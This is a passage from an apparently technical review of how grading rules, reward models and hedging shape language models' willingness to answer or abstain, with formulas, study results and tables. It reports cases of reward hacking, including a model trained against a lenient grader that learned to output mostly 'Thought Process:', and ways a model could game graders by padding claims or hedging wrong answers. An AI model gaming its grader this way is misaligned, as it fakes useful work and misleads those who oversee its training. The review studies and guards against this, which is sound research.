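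Feng and colleagues' grader does better because it looks up facts when an answer doesn't match the references. A language model searches Wikipedia using only the question, then fills in a fixed form that a program scores.

A designer who has measured f and g on a hand-graded sample can also correct the payoffs by setting the nominal threshold to f + t(1 − f − g), where t is the true threshold. For the rule-based maths checker and a true threshold of 75%, the nominal threshold is 67%, so the penalty should be about 2 instead of 3.

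Stated confidence doesn't avoid the problem, because a model trained on a grader's verdicts learns the probability that the grader will accept its answer. In their pilot, Feng and colleagues compared raw stated confidence with confidence rules they had fitted and chosen using exact-match grades. At an 80% threshold, the chosen rules accepted 57 fewer right answers per 100 and only 8 fewer wrong ones. On new questions the harm was much smaller, and may have been zero.

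Studies of RLVR often find that random grading errors do limited damage. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) argues that training still helps, only more slowly, as long as 1 − f − g is positive. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of questions still reached 72% accuracy on the maths problems, compared with 76% without the errors. These findings don't extend to models that can abstain, because the errors shrink the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers but don't change the reward for abstaining. With f and g both at 40%, even an answer that is certain to be correct has only a 60% chance of being accepted, so a model with a 75% threshold should never answer.

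The formula also assumes that the errors are spread evenly. Gupta and Joshi report a grader that rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. With a 75% threshold, that grader would teach a model to abstain on hard problems it had solved. Worse, a model can learn to trigger some errors. One language-model grader accepted empty phrases that sounded like the start of an argument, and after a model was trained against it, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Neither a penalty nor a correction based on average error rates helps in that case, because the grader almost never applies the penalty to those replies.

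### Rewards for separate claims

A long answer can be mostly right but still contain errors. A biography with ten independent claims, each 90% likely to be right, has only a 35% chance of containing no errors. A model that withholds any answer less than 75% likely to be entirely right would withhold this biography, although nine of its ten claims are right on average. If a grader instead scores each claim separately, giving 1 point for a right claim, 0 for an omitted one and −3 for a wrong one, the biography earns six points on average.

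This creates new ways to earn points without being useful. If the designer adds up the scores, the model can pad its answer with obviously true claims. If the designer averages them, the model does best by making one safe claim and stopping. A list of the facts a good answer should contain would help with both problems, but someone has to write it.

Wu and colleagues extended their work on stated confidence to the individual steps of a maths solution. Later steps often depend on earlier ones, so replacing a doubtful step with "I don't know" can make the rest incoherent. Their model therefore writes the whole solution and gives a confidence for each step, and a program highlights the steps whose confidence is below the user's threshold.

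They had no labels showing which steps were right, only whether the final answer was. To train the model anyway, they combined the confidences into one number for the whole solution and applied the Brier score to that number and the final result. They tried two ways of combining them:

- **Product.** This treats the steps as independent. A wrong ten-step solution with 80% confidence in every step gets an overall confidence of 11%, which looks reasonable, so the model has little incentive to lower its confidence in any particular step.
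- **Minimum.** The overall confidence equals the lowest confidence of any step. To reach 11%, the model has to give at least one step 11%, and it does best to choose the step most likely to be wrong.

Wu and colleagues tested both versions on BeyondAIME and used GPT-5 to grade each step. "Confidence ratio" and "ranking" compare right steps with wrong ones, as they did for whole answers. The logarithm of the confidence ratio was 0.301 for the minimum, 0.183 for the product and 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last two columns give scores per 100 steps at a penalty of 1, calculated from their results.

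| Model | Steps right | Confidence ratio | Ranking | Score if it shows everything | Score if it flags steps below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 56% | 1.03 | 62% | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen3-4B, product | 50% | 1.20 | 74% | −1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B, minimum | 54% | 1.35 | 79% | 7 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 1.02 | 72% | 78 | 78 |

Training on final results alone taught the model something about which steps were wrong, and the minimum worked better than the product. But at this penalty, the model trained with the minimum scored only three points more than the untrained model, partly because fewer of its steps were right. Its average calibration error was still 26 percentage points.

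Wu and colleagues also considered using the network that predicts rewards during training, which had worked well for whole answers. But it failed on individual steps because its prediction dropped when the solution reached a contradiction, not at the earlier mistake that caused the contradiction.

### Rewards learned from human preferences

No program can check advice, summaries and many other kinds of response. Developers collect pairs of responses, ask people which they prefer, and train a reward model to predict the choice. They then train the language model on the reward model's scores. Nobody sets λ in this process, so the rewards for making errors, expressing doubt and abstaining depend on what the reward model has learned from people's choices.

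Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models favored high stated confidence. They added a high confidence score to one copy of each response and a low score to another. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, whether people had originally chosen or rejected the response. Language models' stated confidence was also higher after training on human preferences than before.

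Their simplest remedy was to train the reward model further, so that it preferred high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. On GSM8K, this cut one model's calibration error by 6.4 percentage points compared with standard training, and accuracy rose by 2.7 points. Another remedy adds a bonus to the reward:

2 × (reward − running average) × (stated confidence − 0.5).

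If a model states 90% confidence, a response that scores 1 above the average gains 0.8 points and one that scores 1 below loses 0.8. The bonus improved calibration in tests, but it isn't a proper scoring rule, since a model maximizes it by stating 100% confidence whenever it expects an above-average reward and 0% otherwise.

The bias has persisted since that work. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a standard ranking. They argue that a good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. All five preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the right answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. Reward models may be penalizing hedging more than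 they reward emphasis. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which reward models scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative rewards.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining by finding and removing the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates hedged from plain wording. The corrected reward models preferred plain answers when they could identify the right answer and hedged answers when they couldn't. Overall accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. A similar correction for stated confidence was less dependable. It doubled the link between confidence and correctness in one reward model but, at the same strength, cut it by more than half in another. Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model with the corrected rewards to see whether it would hedge more sensibly.

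However, preference training doesn't always reduce abstention. When Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive versions of the open Tülu 3 model, abstention on unanswerable questions tended to improve during fine-tuning on examples and on preferences, except where context was missing. Abstention got worse in the final RLVR stage.

### Answers that hedge

A model can also avoid a penalty by hedging if the grader counts hedged guesses as abstentions, as AA-Omniscience's grading sometimes does. Suppose the grader gives full credit for hedged answers that are right but counts a share h of those that are wrong as abstentions. The average payoff is then p − (1 − p)(1 − h)λ, so the effective penalty is (1 − h)λ. With λ = 3 and h = 2/3, the effective penalty is 1, and the threshold for answering falls from 75% to 50%. If the grader counts every hedged wrong answer as an abstention, a hedged guess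 can never lose points, just as under accuracy-only grading.

The choice of grading rule can change a model's score a lot. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* classified the same 1,000 replies from OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in two ways. At a 75% threshold, the model averaged −0.23 points when a language model judged each whole reply, and −0.54 when a program looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. Differences in which replies counted as abstentions accounted for 0.27 of the 0.31-point gap. In a random sample of replies from the study's main models, the language-model grader agreed with human labels 97% of the time and the program 84%. The program missed many abstentions because they contained no clear declaration such as "I don't know".

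Very broad definitions of abstention cause the opposite problem. AbstentionBench counts expressions of uncertainty and caveats as abstentions, which suits a test of whether models notice that a question is flawed. If used for training, the same definition would reward a model for adding a caveat to every guess.

Penalizing hedges wouldn't be a good solution either. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, counts words such as "possibly" and "might" and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each hedge beyond a set quota. Five excess hedges reduce the reward to 61% of its original value. In a ternary reward, this would encourage hedging on wrong answers, because five excess hedges would shrink a penalty of −3 to about −1.8. Counting words also discourages honest doubt as much as evasion.

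Users benefit from hedges in the right places. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging all the incorrect statements and no others cut people's acceptance of the incorrect statements from 59% to 34%, with no significant effect on correct ones. When the hedges instead followed an automatic estimate of uncertainty, only 69% of the hedged statements were incorrect. Acceptance of the correct statements hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%, though the differences in this version of the experiment weren't statistically significant overall.

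A grader should therefore classify a reply by the answers it offers the user, whatever its tone. The table applies this rule to a question whose answer is Lyon.

| Reply | Classification | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably Lyon, but I'm not certain." | Right answer | 1 |
| "I can't be sure, but many sources say Paris." | Wrong answer | −3 |
| "Either Lyon or Paris." | Two answers, averaged | −1 |
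| "I don't know. It's a city in France." | Abstention | 0 |

Averaging the candidates' payoffs removes the incentive to list several, because the expected average can't be higher than the expected payoff of the most likely candidate. Feng and colleagues' form likewise records whether a reply commits to an answer, and a reply with several candidates gets only a quarter of a point. If the model attaches a probability to each candidate, a proper scoring rule is more suitable than a ternary reward.

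In training, it is simpler to require a final line that contains either one answer or "I don't know", as Song and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues did. The grader still has to read the whole reply, since a model could end with "I don't know" after answering "Paris" earlier in the reply. People should also label a sample of replies periodically during training. If their labels increasingly differ from the grader's on which replies are abstentions, the model may be learning to exploit the grader.
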